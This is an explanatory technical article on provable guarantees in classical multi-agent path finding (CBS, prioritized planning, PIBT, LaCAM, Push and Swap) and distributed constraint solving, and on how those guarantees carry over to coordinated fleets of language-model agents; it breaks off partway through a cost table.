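# What provable guarantees from classical multi-agent planning offer fleets of language-model agents

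## What a coordination guarantee is, and what a fleet of language-model agents is

Multi-agent planning is the part of computer science that deals with several agents, such as robots or programs, working towards their goals at the same time. Researchers have proved that some algorithms keep agents from colliding, some find a plan whenever one exists, and some find an optimal plan. The proofs assume that agents follow their instructions exactly.

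A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, repeatedly chooses the next action, message or tool call. A *fleet* is a group of agents that act at the same time on a shared space or data. No theorem describes what a large language model will choose next, but engineers can place an ordinary program, a *coordinator*, between the models and the world to decide which proposed actions take effect, and when. *Wrapping* a fleet means ensuring that its models' proposals take effect only through the coordinator. How much of the classical theory applies to a wrapped fleet depends on what the proofs assume.

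### Guarantees as conditional statements

A coordination guarantee is a theorem that some property holds if the world matches a formal model and the agents behave as the proof assumes. The *formal model* consists of the states, actions, costs and constraints that the theorem is about.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) gives an example from software. Each task has a declared scope, which is the set of files it will write, and a list of contracts it relies on, such as the field names of an interface that another agent maintains. Muku's planner lets two agents run at once only if their scopes share no file, and it merges a change to a contract before any work that uses the contract. If the declared scopes are accurate and the dependencies form no cycle, the planner guarantees that agents running at once never write to the same file and that work using a contract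 is never merged before the change to that contract.

Muku concedes that this looks like a tautology and treats whether the premises hold as the research question. The scopes came from hand-written declarations, so Muku assumed they were accurate and tested whether agents stay inside them. None of the five agents strayed, but with so few agents, the 95% Wilson interval still allows a true straying rate of about 43%.

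For robots, the premises concern motion. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual formal model. Its input is a graph, with a start vertex and a target vertex for each agent. Time advances in discrete steps, and every action takes exactly one step. Each agent occupies one vertex at a time, and at each step it either waits there or moves to a neighbouring vertex. *Multi-agent path finding* (MAPF) is the problem of finding routes in this model that never conflict.

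Many warehouse robots cannot move like that. They must rotate before driving in a new direction (Tao, Yu and Hu, *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints*, 2026), and a rotating robot still occupies the vertex that the plan has already given to the next robot. The theorem remains true, but the robots may collide unless the planner models turning or a separate program makes the second robot wait. *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (Owicki and Lamport, 1982) gives the general condition that results proved for a model hold for an implementation if the model allows every execution the implementation can produce.

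### The properties that planners prove

If π_i[x] is the position of agent i after x steps, two plans have a *vertex conflict* when π_i[x] = π_j[x] for some x, and a *swapping conflict* when π_i[x+1] = π_j[x] and π_j[x+1] = π_i[x] for some x. Collision-free plans have neither. Stern and colleagues also define a *following conflict*, in which an agent enters a vertex that another agent has just left. Most search-based planners permit this, so robots with collision-free plans can still drive directly behind one another.

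| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-freedom | No two agents ever occupy the same place, or swap places, in the same time step | Two robots that meet in a one-lane aisle never trade cells |
| Completeness | The algorithm finds a solution whenever one exists; a stronger form also reports when none exists | Two robots face each other in an aisle with one side bay, and the planner finds the plan in which one pulls into the bay |
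| Optimality | The solution has the lowest cost under the stated cost function | If the least possible total travel time is 1,000 steps, the plan takes 1,000 |
| Bounded suboptimality | The solution costs at most a stated factor w times the optimum | With w = 1.02 and an optimum of 1,000 steps, the plan takes at most 1,020 |
| Deadlock | Agents wait for each other in a circle and none can proceed | One agent holds file A and waits for file B, while another holds B and waits for A |
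| Livelock | Agents keep acting but make no progress | Two robots sidestep in the same direction again and again |

Prioritized planning, a common shortcut, loses completeness. Agents plan one after another, and each must avoid the paths already fixed. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that this can miss a solution that exists. Suppose the side bay is close to the first robot, which plans first and drives straight through. The second robot then has no path, although the pair could have passed if the first had waited in the bay. Some completeness results cover only a smaller problem. A lemma in *Towards Information-Optimized Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) shows that a planner repairing one agent's path within a limited time window, with the other agents' plans fixed, finds a collision-free path if one exists under those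 restrictions. The lemma does not cover cases in which another agent would have to give way.

Optimality depends on the cost function. The two usual choices are *makespan*, the time until the last agent arrives, and *sum of costs*, the total of the agents' travel times. Suppose one plan brings two robots home in 4 and 10 steps, and another brings each home in 8. The first plan has the lower sum of costs (14 against 16), but the second has the lower makespan (8 against 10). Planners can also use other cost functions. For example, *Conflict Mitigation in Shared Environments using Flow-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026) adjusts the cost of each edge for traffic flow, so its planner's guarantee holds for the adjusted costs.

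An algorithm can guarantee that a plan costs at most w times the optimal cost C* without finding C*, which takes a lot of computation. *New Mechanisms in Flex Distribution for Bounded Suboptimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Chan, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes how. Its algorithm maintains a lower bound LB on the optimal cost. Since LB is never greater than C*, any plan that costs at most w · LB also costs at most w · C*.

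### Safety and progress

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties of concurrent programs into two classes. A *safety* property states that something will not happen, such as a collision between robots. A *liveness* property, or progress property, states that something must happen, such as the eventual arrival of every robot. Safety alone is easy to guarantee, since code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification, as *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) observes. For example, a coordinator that rejects every action prevents all collisions but also stops the fleet from delivering anything.

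Owicki and Lamport count freedom from deadlock as a safety property, because a deadlock is a state that the system must never enter. Freedom from livelock is a progress property, which no finite observation can refute because the awaited event might still come. Engineers replace it with something they can check. In *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025), agents controlled by a neural network often oscillate between two positions. The search program checks the last few steps, typically fewer than three, and if an agent that has not reached its goal has returned to a recent position, a fixed rule overrides the network. A deadline can also be checked. "The robot arrives within a minute" is a safety property, because it has failed if the minute ends before the robot arrives.

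Progress also requires more of the agents than safety does. Owicki and Lamport point out that many programs make progress only if scheduling is *fair*, meaning that every process gets a chance to proceed. Safety properties hold even when it isn't. When a coordinator controls all movement, an agent that never answers cannot cause a collision, but it can still block an aisle or hold a file that everyone else needs.

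### Fleets of robots and fleets of software agents

Some language models direct robots. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, ran twenty simulated robots on a map of about 67 by 38 metres. An operator types a command, a model turns it into a structured plan, and a classical planner works out the routes. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) divides the work similarly for warehouse robots. No two robots may share a position, and the planner either returns a timed path or reports that it found none. It never changes a robot's assignment, so a robot assigned the wrong destination gets a valid route to it.

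Other agents share repositories, documents and live services. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes 16 agents that worked on one code base and, over nearly 2,000 sessions, produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its Claude agents wrote in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. Those agents worked through Prove2Me, a platform that tracks dependencies between theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build it.

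On a map, it is clear what counts as a collision. In software, someone has to decide what counts as a place, such as a file, a function or a database row. Muku tested a case in which one agent renames an invoice field and changes its unit from dollars to cents while a second agent writes code against the old field. The two edits touch different files and merge without a reported conflict, but the resulting code is broken. A rule that keeps agents in separate files can miss textual conflicts too. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 715 pairs of overlapping pull requests (proposed changes to a code base). In 47.3% of the textual conflicts, the two sides had authored changes to entirely different files. The sample was stratified, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary work, but it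 does show that working in separate files is not enough to prevent conflicts. Database researchers use a broader standard, *serializability*, which requires the result of concurrent work to match the result of running the agents one at a time in some order.

### What language models change

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that groups of language models share with older distributed systems: each agent sees only its local context, agents communicate by messages, they work concurrently, and any of them can fail. It also notes that, unlike those systems, language models exchange messages in ordinary language and fail through errors of meaning rather than clean crashes.

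A language model's answer is a sample from a probability distribution, so its output can vary even when the input is the same. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) argues that this breaks an assumption of most classical coordination theory. The objection is weaker for safety proofs, because Lamport's 1977 method already allowed a process to choose arbitrarily among several next steps and required the proof to hold for every choice. Variation is a problem when a proof requires each agent to execute a particular algorithm, or when a language model can produce an action that the formal model leaves out.

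Language-model agents send each other messages in free text, whereas classical agents often used formal languages designed to prevent misreading. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) warn in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that natural language brings the ambiguity back. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov add that meaning can drift over several rounds of messages with no obvious error at any one step. A coordinator can require a fixed message format, but this doesn't ensure that the content is true.

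Inference is slow, and its duration is hard to predict. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the slowest sub-agent delays the entire run. Such delays don't affect proofs like Owicki and Lamport's, which assume nothing about relative speeds beyond fairness, but they do matter in path finding, where every action must take exactly one time step.

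Language-model agents don't always follow instructions. In Muku's test with the renamed invoice field, the planner gave the second agent exact instructions for adapting. All 15 runs with the large model Claude Opus 4.8 produced working code, but only three of five did with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A coordinator that only gives instructions relies on agents to follow them, while one that can refuse writes can block a forbidden one even when an agent ignores its instructions.

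### Four places a model can take

The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) sorts the uses of language models by level of control, from task allocation through motion planning to motor commands. The division of decisions between the model and an ordinary program matters more for a guarantee than the level of control.

A language model can translate a request into goals and costs and leave the planning to a classical solver. *PIP-LLM* (2025) does this for robot teams with a formal planning language and integer programming, a method for optimizing over whole-number choices. The solver's guarantee then applies to the translated problem, even if the translation misstates what the user meant. In one session with Tuzov and colleagues' system, an operator asked for a column, but the model produced positions side by side, and the plan still passed every structural check.

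A language model can also propose or rank actions that another program accepts or rejects. SayCan, an early robot planner that Tuzov and colleagues discuss, combines a language model's estimate of how useful a skill would be with a separate estimate of whether the robot can execute it at that moment. In LLM-Modulo, external checkers evaluate what the model proposes. A safety proof can still hold if the checker enforces every constraint in the formal model, because rejecting a bad proposal delays the system but doesn't violate a constraint.

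Sometimes the model carries out the coordination algorithm itself, by writing all the routes or by negotiating with other models over who does what. No ordinary program then catches its mistakes before they take effect, and the algorithm's proof applies only if the model executes each step correctly. Tuzov and colleagues cite tests in which models failed on room and maze maps when they generated the routes directly.

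Finally, a model can write the workflow that other agents follow. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) presents LATTE, a system in which agents jointly build a graph of tasks and dependencies and revise it as they work. An ordinary program can check such a graph for cycles and enforce the order of its tasks, but it has no general way to detect a dependency that the models omitted.

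### What theorems, experiments and records can show

Theorems are the place to start because they identify the premises that need checking. A proof can also cover every order in which agents might act, though only within the formal model. Two agents that take ten indivisible steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three such agents in more than five trillion. Lamport gave this growth as the reason exhaustive testing of concurrent programs is impossible.

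Controlled experiments come next, since they can measure whether a premise holds and what happens when it fails. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) introduces 155 coding tasks for pairs of agents. Using only two agents makes causes easier to isolate but doesn't show what happens with fifty. Some experiments also change too many things at once to separate their effects. Muku's planner gave agents earlier and more specific information than the rival warning system did, as well as separate scopes and a merge order, so the live comparison measures only the combined effect of these differences.

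Records of running fleets come last. They can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, under conditions that nobody simplified, but they seldom show the causes, and someone has chosen what to keep. Tuzov and colleagues report 18 simulation runs from development rather than commercial service, all of which met their task conditions. Two of the 18 replaced runs that had stalled at four of five tasks before a software change. The researchers disclose the substitution and decline to estimate a completion rate from the series.

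## Proofs for finding paths without collisions

An instance of multi-agent path finding consists of a graph G = (V, E) and k robots, each with a start vertex s_i and a goal vertex g_i. A solution gives every robot a path from s_i to g_i without vertex or swapping conflicts. After its last step, a robot stays on its goal and remains an obstacle to the others.

Makespan and sum of costs both count a robot's time until it reaches its goal for the last time. A robot that arrives early, waits on its goal and then moves aside for another robot therefore adds the whole wait to the sum of costs.

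### A corridor with a side bay

In the smallest interesting instances, two robots need to trade places. In one example, cells A, B and C lie in a line, and a side bay D opens off B. Robot 1 must go from A to C, and robot 2 from C to A.

```
A - B - C
    |
    D
```

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | A | B | D | B | C |
| Robot 2 | C | C | B | A | A |

This plan has a sum of costs of 4 + 3 = 7 and a makespan of 4, both the lowest possible. Robots on a line cannot change their order without swapping, so one of them has to enter D, and a trip through D takes at least 4 steps. The other robot needs at least 3 steps. To finish in 2, robot 2 would have to be in B at step 1 and in A at step 2. But robot 1 can leave A only through B, so the robots would either meet in B or swap. If both robots entered D, the sum would be at least 8.

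The optimum depends on the rules for movement. At step 2, robot 2 enters B just as robot 1 leaves it, which is a following conflict. If the formal model forbids these conflicts, each robot has to wait for a cell to be empty before entering it, and the lowest possible sum of costs rises to 10 and the lowest possible makespan to 6.

### Conflict-Based Search

A planner could treat the whole fleet as one large robot and search its joint positions. On a grid, each robot can wait or move in four directions, so 20 robots have 5^20 joint moves, about 95 trillion, from a single position. Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding*, avoid this by planning for one robot at a time. Their algorithm, *Conflict-Based Search* (CBS), builds a tree in which every node holds a list of constraints, one path per robot and the total cost of those paths.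 It works as follows:

1. Find a shortest path for each robot, ignoring all the others. These paths and an empty list of constraints form the root of the tree.
2. Among the open nodes, meaning those not yet examined, select the one with the lowest cost.
3. Check its paths against each other, one time step at a time. If they have no conflict, return them as the solution.
4. Otherwise, take the first conflict. Suppose robots i and j are both at vertex v at time t. Create two child nodes that inherit the existing constraints. In one child, add the constraint that robot i must not be at v at time t. In the other, add the same constraint for robot j.
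5. In each child, find a new shortest path for the newly constrained robot. If it has one, add the child to the open nodes. Return to step 2.

Swapping conflicts work the same way, except that each new constraint forbids one robot to travel along the shared edge at that time step.

In the side-bay example, the root contains the paths A, B, C and C, B, A, with a total cost of 4. Both robots are in B at step 1. In the child that keeps robot 1 out of B at that step, robot 1 waits once and the cost rises to 5. Robot 1 now moves from A to B while robot 2 moves from B to A, which is a swap. Splitting again gives two nodes of cost 6, both still with conflicts. CBS must process every node that costs less than 7 before it returns the plan in the table or its mirror image, in which robot 2 uses the bay.

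### Why a split never discards a valid solution

Each constraint removes some paths, but Sharon and colleagues prove that the best plan remains available. They say a node *permits* a valid solution if the solution obeys all of the node's constraints. The root has no constraints, so it permits every valid solution.

Suppose that a node permits a valid solution p, and that CBS splits this node because robots i and j are both at v at time t. Since p has no conflicts, at least one of the two robots is not at v at time t in p. So p obeys the constraint on that robot, and the child with that constraint permits p. By induction, some open node permits p at every stage of the search.

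Optimality requires one more fact. A node's cost is the sum of the shortest paths that obey its constraints, and these paths may still conflict. Removing the conflicts can only add to the cost, so a node never costs more than any valid solution it permits. Let G be the node whose paths CBS returns, p any valid solution, and N an open node that permits p. CBS always selects the cheapest open node, so

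cost(G) ≤ cost(N) ≤ cost(p).

CBS therefore returns an optimal solution. The second inequality fails if the single-robot planner returns a longer path than necessary, which is why *AOC-CBS* (2026) lists optimal single-robot planning among the properties the proof requires.

Splits can use other constraints. *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (2021) calls two constraints *mutually disjunctive* if no pair of conflict-free paths violates both of them, and splitting on such constraints preserves the guarantees. *Multi-Agent Corridor Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ni and Ye, 2026) adds the condition that each side of the split must block at least one path in the current plan, because otherwise a child could repeat its parent's plan.

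Better constraints help CBS most in corridors. When two robots enter a corridor of length k from opposite ends, an ordinary split only postpones their meeting by a step, and the number of nodes CBS expands grows as 2^(k+1), or about two million for a corridor of length 20. A *range constraint* instead keeps one robot away from its exit for as long as it could get there only by colliding with the other, so one split resolves the conflict. Ni and Ye extended the method to groups of robots and proved that it preserves optimality. On standard benchmarks, their planner raised success rates by 8–40% and cut runtimes by 14–67% compared with leading CBS variants.

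### Instances without a solution

If a solution exists, CBS finds one after a finite number of nodes. In a node of cost C, every robot has reached its goal by time C, so no conflict can occur later and no constraint can apply to a later time. There are therefore at most k·|V|·C possible constraints on vertices and k·|E|·C on edges. For the side-bay map at cost 7, these limits are 56 and 84, if each edge counts once in each direction. Because the set of possible constraints is finite, so is the number of nodes at each cost, and CBS finishes all the nodes of one cost before it starts on a higher one.

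This argument assumes that waiting adds to the cost. Sharon and colleagues also mention a cost function called *fuel*, which counts only moves. Robots can then wait for any length of time without adding to the cost, so a limit on cost no longer limits time, and the argument doesn't apply without changes.

Without bay D, the example has no solution, and CBS runs forever. The robots can always wait a little longer before they meet, so the tree keeps growing and never contains a conflict-free node. CBS therefore has only the weaker form of completeness. To get the stronger form, a coordinator has to test whether the instance is solvable before starting CBS.

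Such tests come from an older problem in which numbered pebbles sit on the vertices of a graph, and a move takes one pebble to a neighbouring empty vertex. The 15-puzzle, in which 15 numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four frame, is a special case. In *Coordinating Pebble Motion on Graphs, the Diameter of Permutation Groups, and Applications* (1984), Kornhauser, working with Gary Miller and Paul Spirakis, gave a polynomial-time procedure that decides whether one arrangement can turn into another, for any graph and any number of pebbles. Every solvable instance on n vertices has a solution with O(n³) moves, and some instances need on the order of n³ moves.

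The result attracted so little attention in robotics that conference papers were still calling the question open almost three decades later, as Röger and Helmert (2012) pointed out in *Non-optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding is Solved (Since 1984)*. They explained that the method had fallen into obscurity because its steps are scattered through a series of proofs and, to their knowledge, nobody had implemented it in full. Yu (2013), in *A Linear Time Algorithm for the Feasibility of Pebble Motion on Graphs*, gives a faster method for deciding only whether a solution exists, which runs in time proportional to |V| + |E|.

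The test for whether a plan exists must use the same movement rules as the planner. Suppose three robots fill a triangle of cells and each must move one cell clockwise. If robots can only move into empty cells, as in pebble motion, none of them can move, but if they can rotate together, they solve the instance in one step. *Pebble Motion on Graphs with Rotations* (Yu and Rus, 2012) provides a linear-time test for models that allow rotation, and Sharon and colleagues recommend running this test before CBS. Without rotation, letting robots move in parallel or follow each other into cells as they are vacated does not change whether a plan exists, according to *The Small Solution Hypothesis for MAPF on Strongly Connected Directed Graphs* (2022).

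*On the Completeness of Conflict-Based Search* (2024) considers a more realistic model, in which robots have physical size and moves have different durations. Two such robots can collide while travelling along different edges, so an instance that is solvable for points on a graph may be unsolvable for these robots. No polynomial-time solvability test covers this case, and the paper instead prunes repeated states to make the search space finite.

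### The difficulty of finding the best plan

It is easy to decide whether a plan exists, but finding the best one is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every instance unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *A Summary of Adaptation of Techniques from Search-based Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2018) collects proofs that this holds for both makespan and sum of costs, even on planar graphs, which can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing edges. Accepting a slightly worse plan does not necessarily help, because it is also NP-hard to guarantee a makespan within any fixed factor below 4/3 of the optimum.

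One-way aisles make planning harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Multi-Agent Pathfinding on Directed Graphs* (2019) proves that even deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard when edges have directions. The 2022 proof of the small solution hypothesis completed the classification by showing that every solvable instance has a short plan, and Tan and Grastien, in *Inapproximability of Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding Problems*, accordingly describe the decision problem as NP-complete.

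Planning is much easier when robots are interchangeable. Sharon and colleagues note that if any robot may take any goal, a method based on network flows solves the problem in polynomial time. In the side-bay example, the two robots could then stay where they are.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and actual running times depend heavily on the shape of the map. Sharon and colleagues compare CBS with a joint search on a map where two robots must pass through the same cell and each has m equally good ways to approach it. The joint search expands m² + 3 states and CBS expands 2m + 14, or 10,003 and 214 when m = 100. In a small open area where many equally short paths cross, the joint search expands 8 states and CBS expands 54. Their experiments on an empty 8 × 8 grid used 3 to 21 robots and stopped any run that took more than five minutes.

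### Prioritized planning and bounded suboptimality

Larger fleets need faster planners, which offer weaker guarantees. Prioritized planning, in which each robot plans around the paths that earlier robots have reserved, fails on the side-bay map whichever robot goes first. If robot 1 reserves A, B, C, robot 2 has to leave C by step 2, but it would meet robot 1 in B at step 1 or swap with it at step 2. Reversing the order creates the same problem for robot 1, so prioritized planning is incomplete even if it tries every order.

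An instance is *well-formed* if every robot has a route from its start to its goal that avoids the starts and goals of all the others. Prioritized planning is complete on such instances, provided that each robot also avoids the start cells of robots that have not planned yet. Each robot can wait at its start, which earlier robots avoid, until they have all parked at their goals. It can then follow its own route, which avoids both the parked robots and those still waiting to leave. A path therefore exists for every robot, whatever order they plan in. Warehouse designers can meet this condition by placing stations and parking spaces off the aisles. The side-bay map violates it because each robot's goal is the other's start.

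Bounded-suboptimal search still guarantees a limit on plan cost. *Enhanced Conflict-Based Search* (ECBS), which *Unconstraining Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2024) describes, searches the same kind of tree as CBS but does not always select the lowest-cost node. It maintains a lower bound on the optimal cost and a *focal list* of the open nodes that cost at most w times this bound. It may select any node on the list and typically prefers one with few conflicts. Its plans therefore cost at most w times the optimum. A widely used successor, EECBS, gives the same guarantee but chooses nodes using cost estimates that it learns during the search.

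With w = 1.2, the side-bay plan's cost can be at most 8.4, so it must be 7 or 8 because costs are whole numbers. With w = 1.02, the plan must be optimal. ECBS and EECBS search a constraint tree, so they too can run forever on an unsolvable instance.

### Planning one step at a time

*Priority Inheritance with Backtracking* (PIBT) plans one step at a time for the whole fleet. It considers the robots in order of priority, and each one tries to reserve the neighbouring cell closest to its goal. If a lower-priority robot stands in that cell, that robot temporarily inherits the higher priority and has to choose its own next cell immediately. That choice may push a third robot, and so on. If the last robot in the chain has nowhere to go, the one that pushed it tries its next-best cell.

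PIBT checks every reservation for vertex and swapping conflicts, and the whole fleet can always stay put, so each step is free of collisions on any graph. To ensure progress, PIBT raises a robot's priority at each step until it reaches its goal, then lowers it, so every robot that has not arrived eventually gets the highest priority. If each pair of neighbouring cells lies on a common cycle of at least three cells, the robot with the highest priority can always advance. When it moves from u to v, it pushes any robot in v along the cycle, and that robot may push others. Even if the cycle is full, the last robot in the chain can move into u, which the first robot is leaving.

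*Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) states the condition more loosely, requiring only that every cell lies on some cycle, which is not quite sufficient. Suppose a single edge joins two triangles of cells, and every cell contains a robot. Each cell lies on a cycle, but no robot can cross the joining edge without a swap.

On suitable graphs, every robot eventually reaches its goal, a guarantee that *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) calls *reachability*. *winPIBT* (2019) points out that this is not completeness, because the robots need not all be on their goals at the same time. A robot that has arrived may have to move away to let another pass. This matters less in warehouses, where a robot usually receives a new destination when it arrives.

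The side-bay map has no cycles, and PIBT gets stuck on it. If robot 1 has the higher priority, it moves to B and then tries to enter C. Robot 2 cannot leave C without swapping places with robot 1, so robot 1 has to choose another move. It stays in B, which is one step from its goal, because A and D are both two steps away. Neither robot has arrived, so their order of priority never changes and neither moves again.

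The proof also assumes that when PIBT assigns a robot a move, the robot leaves its cell in the same time step. Robots that must turn before moving break this assumption, and Tao and colleagues developed a modified version of PIBT for them.

Plans from PIBT can be arbitrarily poor, because the robot with the highest priority takes its preferred cell even if this delays everyone else. Gandotra, Veerapaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT*, tried to remedy this by using spare computing time to improve each step. They proved that their method converges to the best possible single step, judged as if the robots would not meet again afterwards. In tests with 20 to 1,000 robots, the method consistently improved single steps but made no significant difference to the quality of complete plans, so choosing the best next step by this measure evidently does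 not reliably lead to the best plan.

### Adding a search to PIBT

*LaCAM* (Okumura, 2022) turned this fast but incomplete method into a complete one. LaCAM searches over *configurations*, lists of every robot's position. From the starting configuration, it uses PIBT to generate one successor, then continues from that successor. Each time it returns to a configuration, it adds a constraint that fixes one robot's next cell, and PIBT must find a successor that satisfies it.

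On the side-bay map, LaCAM reaches the configuration where PIBT gets stuck, with robot 1 in B and robot 2 in C. It then tries constraints on the next move. Once it requires robot 1 to enter D, robot 2 can move into B, and both robots reach their goals in two more steps.

LaCAM is complete because the constraints on each configuration eventually cover every combination of next cells for the robots, so the search can reach every configuration that the robots can. A finite graph has finitely many configurations, so LaCAM either finds a solution or runs out of configurations and reports that none exists. This is the stronger form of completeness, and it requires no separate solvability test. Without bay D, for example, the robots can never change their order, and LaCAM has only three configurations to examine.

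The number of configurations is finite but can be enormous. A hundred robots on a thousand cells have more than 10^297 configurations, so completeness doesn't ensure an answer within any useful deadline. If LaCAM has found no plan when a coordinator stops it after one second, a plan may or may not exist.

LaCAM does not guarantee the quality of its first plan. *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023) introduces LaCAM\*, which keeps searching after it finds a plan and tracks the best known route to every configuration. According to *Engineering LaCAM* (2023), LaCAM\* eventually finds an optimal plan for any cost that is the sum of the costs of individual steps.

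Makespan qualifies, but the sum of costs does not, because the cost of waiting on a goal depends on whether the robot leaves again later. LaCAM\* therefore uses a similar measure, the *sum of loss*, which never counts time spent waiting on a goal. *Anytime Multi-Agent Path Finding using Operation Parallelism in Large Neighborhood Search* (2024) lists makespan and sum of loss as its two objectives. If a robot waits on its goal for ten steps before making way for another, the two measures of summed cost differ by ten. LaCAM\*'s guarantee of eventually reaching the optimum is also weaker than a bound, since a user who stops it early has no guarantee about the plan's quality, whereas the first plan from EECBS is guaranteed to be within w times the optimum.

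The side-bay map separates the planners clearly:

| Planner | With bay D | Without bay D |
|---|---|---|
| CBS | Finds a plan of cost 7 | Runs forever unless a solvability test comes first |
| EECBS with w = 1.2 | Finds a plan of cost 7 or 8 | Runs forever unless a solvability test comes first |
| Prioritized planning | Fails in both orders | Fails in both orders |
| PIBT | Stops with one robot in B | Stops with one robot in B |
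| LaCAM | Finds a plan of unspecified quality | Reports that no plan exists |
| LaCAM\* | Eventually finds a plan with the lowest makespan or sum of loss, whichever the user chose | Reports that no plan exists |

A failure of prioritized planning looks the same in both columns, so a coordinator cannot conclude from it that the task is impossible.

In practice, planners with weaker guarantees are much faster. Gandotra and colleagues report that PIBT computes a step for hundreds of robots in less than a millisecond. The Robot Runners competition required plans for hundreds to thousands of robots within one second. Its winning team used PIBT to plan the next 5 to 15 steps and then improved parts of the plan in parallel. This combination is not guaranteed to reach the optimum. Conflict-based methods can take seconds to find even a first plan for hundreds of robots. *Graph Attention-Guided Search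 for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* calls lacam3, a version of LaCAM\*, a leading planner for large fleets, although the paper's own hybrid, which adds a neural network to LaCAM, found better plans on crowded maps.

### A completeness proof that was wrong

All of these guarantees depend on correct proofs, and published proofs can contain errors. *Push and Swap* (Luna and Bekris, 2011) presents a fast algorithm that it describes as complete for any graph with at least two empty vertices. The algorithm brings the robots to their goals one after another. A robot *pushes* others out of its way where it can. If a robot that has already reached its goal is in the way, the two *swap* places at a vertex with at least three neighbours, and the algorithm then reverses all the moves it made to get them there.

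The paper contained a proof sketch, and a companion paper, *Efficient and Complete Centralized Multi-Robot Path Planning*, announced a full proof. In experiments with hundreds of robots, the algorithm solved all the large instances. Röger and Helmert repeated the completeness claim in 2012.

A year later, *Push and Rotate* (de Wilde, ter Mors and Witteveen, 2013) described four kinds of solvable instance on which Push and Swap can fail. The simplest is a ring of cells on which two neighbouring robots each occupy the other's goal. Both can reach their goals by travelling around the ring in the same direction, one for one step and the other for four. Push and Swap instead moves one robot to its goal and treats it as finished, so the other robot may not push it away. The robots cannot swap either, because a ring has no junction. The error is in a lemma stating that an instance is solvable only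 if two robots can meet at a junction with two empty vertices beside it, which is false for the ring.

The other failures are less obvious:

- A robot that finishes early can block the entrance to a narrow passage that others need in order to trade places, so success depends on the order of planning.
- The procedure for clearing space around a junction overlooks some possible moves, including one in a case that Luna and Bekris had explicitly called unnecessary.
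- When several finished robots have to return to their goals, the procedure can call itself in a situation that its instructions do not cover, which leads to an invalid state.

De Wilde and colleagues repaired the algorithm and proved that the new version, Push and Rotate, is complete for connected graphs with at least two empty vertices. It first divides the map into regions within which robots can trade places. With m empty vertices, two junction areas belong to the same region if the path between them has at most m − 2 edges, a limit Kornhauser had found in 1984. It then handles the regions in an order that prevents finished robots from trapping others. For rings, it chooses a route that doesn't run into a finished robot.

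Optimality proofs have had similar problems. *Fools Rush in Where Angels Fear to Tread in Multi-Goal CBS* (Mouratidis, Nebel and Koenig) finds that some extensions of CBS to robots with several goals return suboptimal plans despite claims that they are optimal.

A coordinator can guard against some of these errors more easily than others. A short program can confirm that a finished plan has no collisions just by comparing the robots' positions at each time step, whichever algorithm produced the plan. This check can't reveal that a more efficient plan exists, or that a planner failed to solve a solvable instance.

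## Proofs for distributed constraint solvers

Path planners such as Conflict-Based Search run as one program that knows every robot's start and goal. In some fleets, no single program has all the information. *The Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues, 1998) explains that collecting the information can take a lot of work, because each agent has to translate what it knows into a common format, and that agents may need to keep some of it private. Distributed constraint solvers are algorithms in which each agent keeps its own part of the problem and the group reaches a joint decision by exchanging messages.

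### The formal model

Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, define a *distributed constraint optimization problem* (DCOP) as a tuple ⟨A, X, D, F, α⟩:

- A is a finite set of agents.
- X is a finite set of variables.
- D gives each variable a finite domain, the set of values it can take.
- F is a finite set of cost functions. Each covers some of the variables and gives every combination of their values a non-negative cost, or the symbol ⊥ if the combination is forbidden.
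- α assigns each variable to the agent that controls it.

A solution gives every variable a value without using a forbidden combination, and an optimal solution has the lowest total cost. Finding an optimal solution is NP-hard. Each agent knows only its own variables, the cost functions that involve them, and its neighbours (the agents with which it shares a cost function). Most of the algorithms assume that each agent controls exactly one variable, so x1 can stand for both the variable and its agent.

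Suppose three software agents each have to run a job in time slot 0 or time slot 1. Agents x1 and x2 use the same database, and x2 and x3 use the same test server, so the problem forms a chain x1–x2–x3. The costs are minutes of delay:

| Values of the pair | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f12, for x1 and x2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
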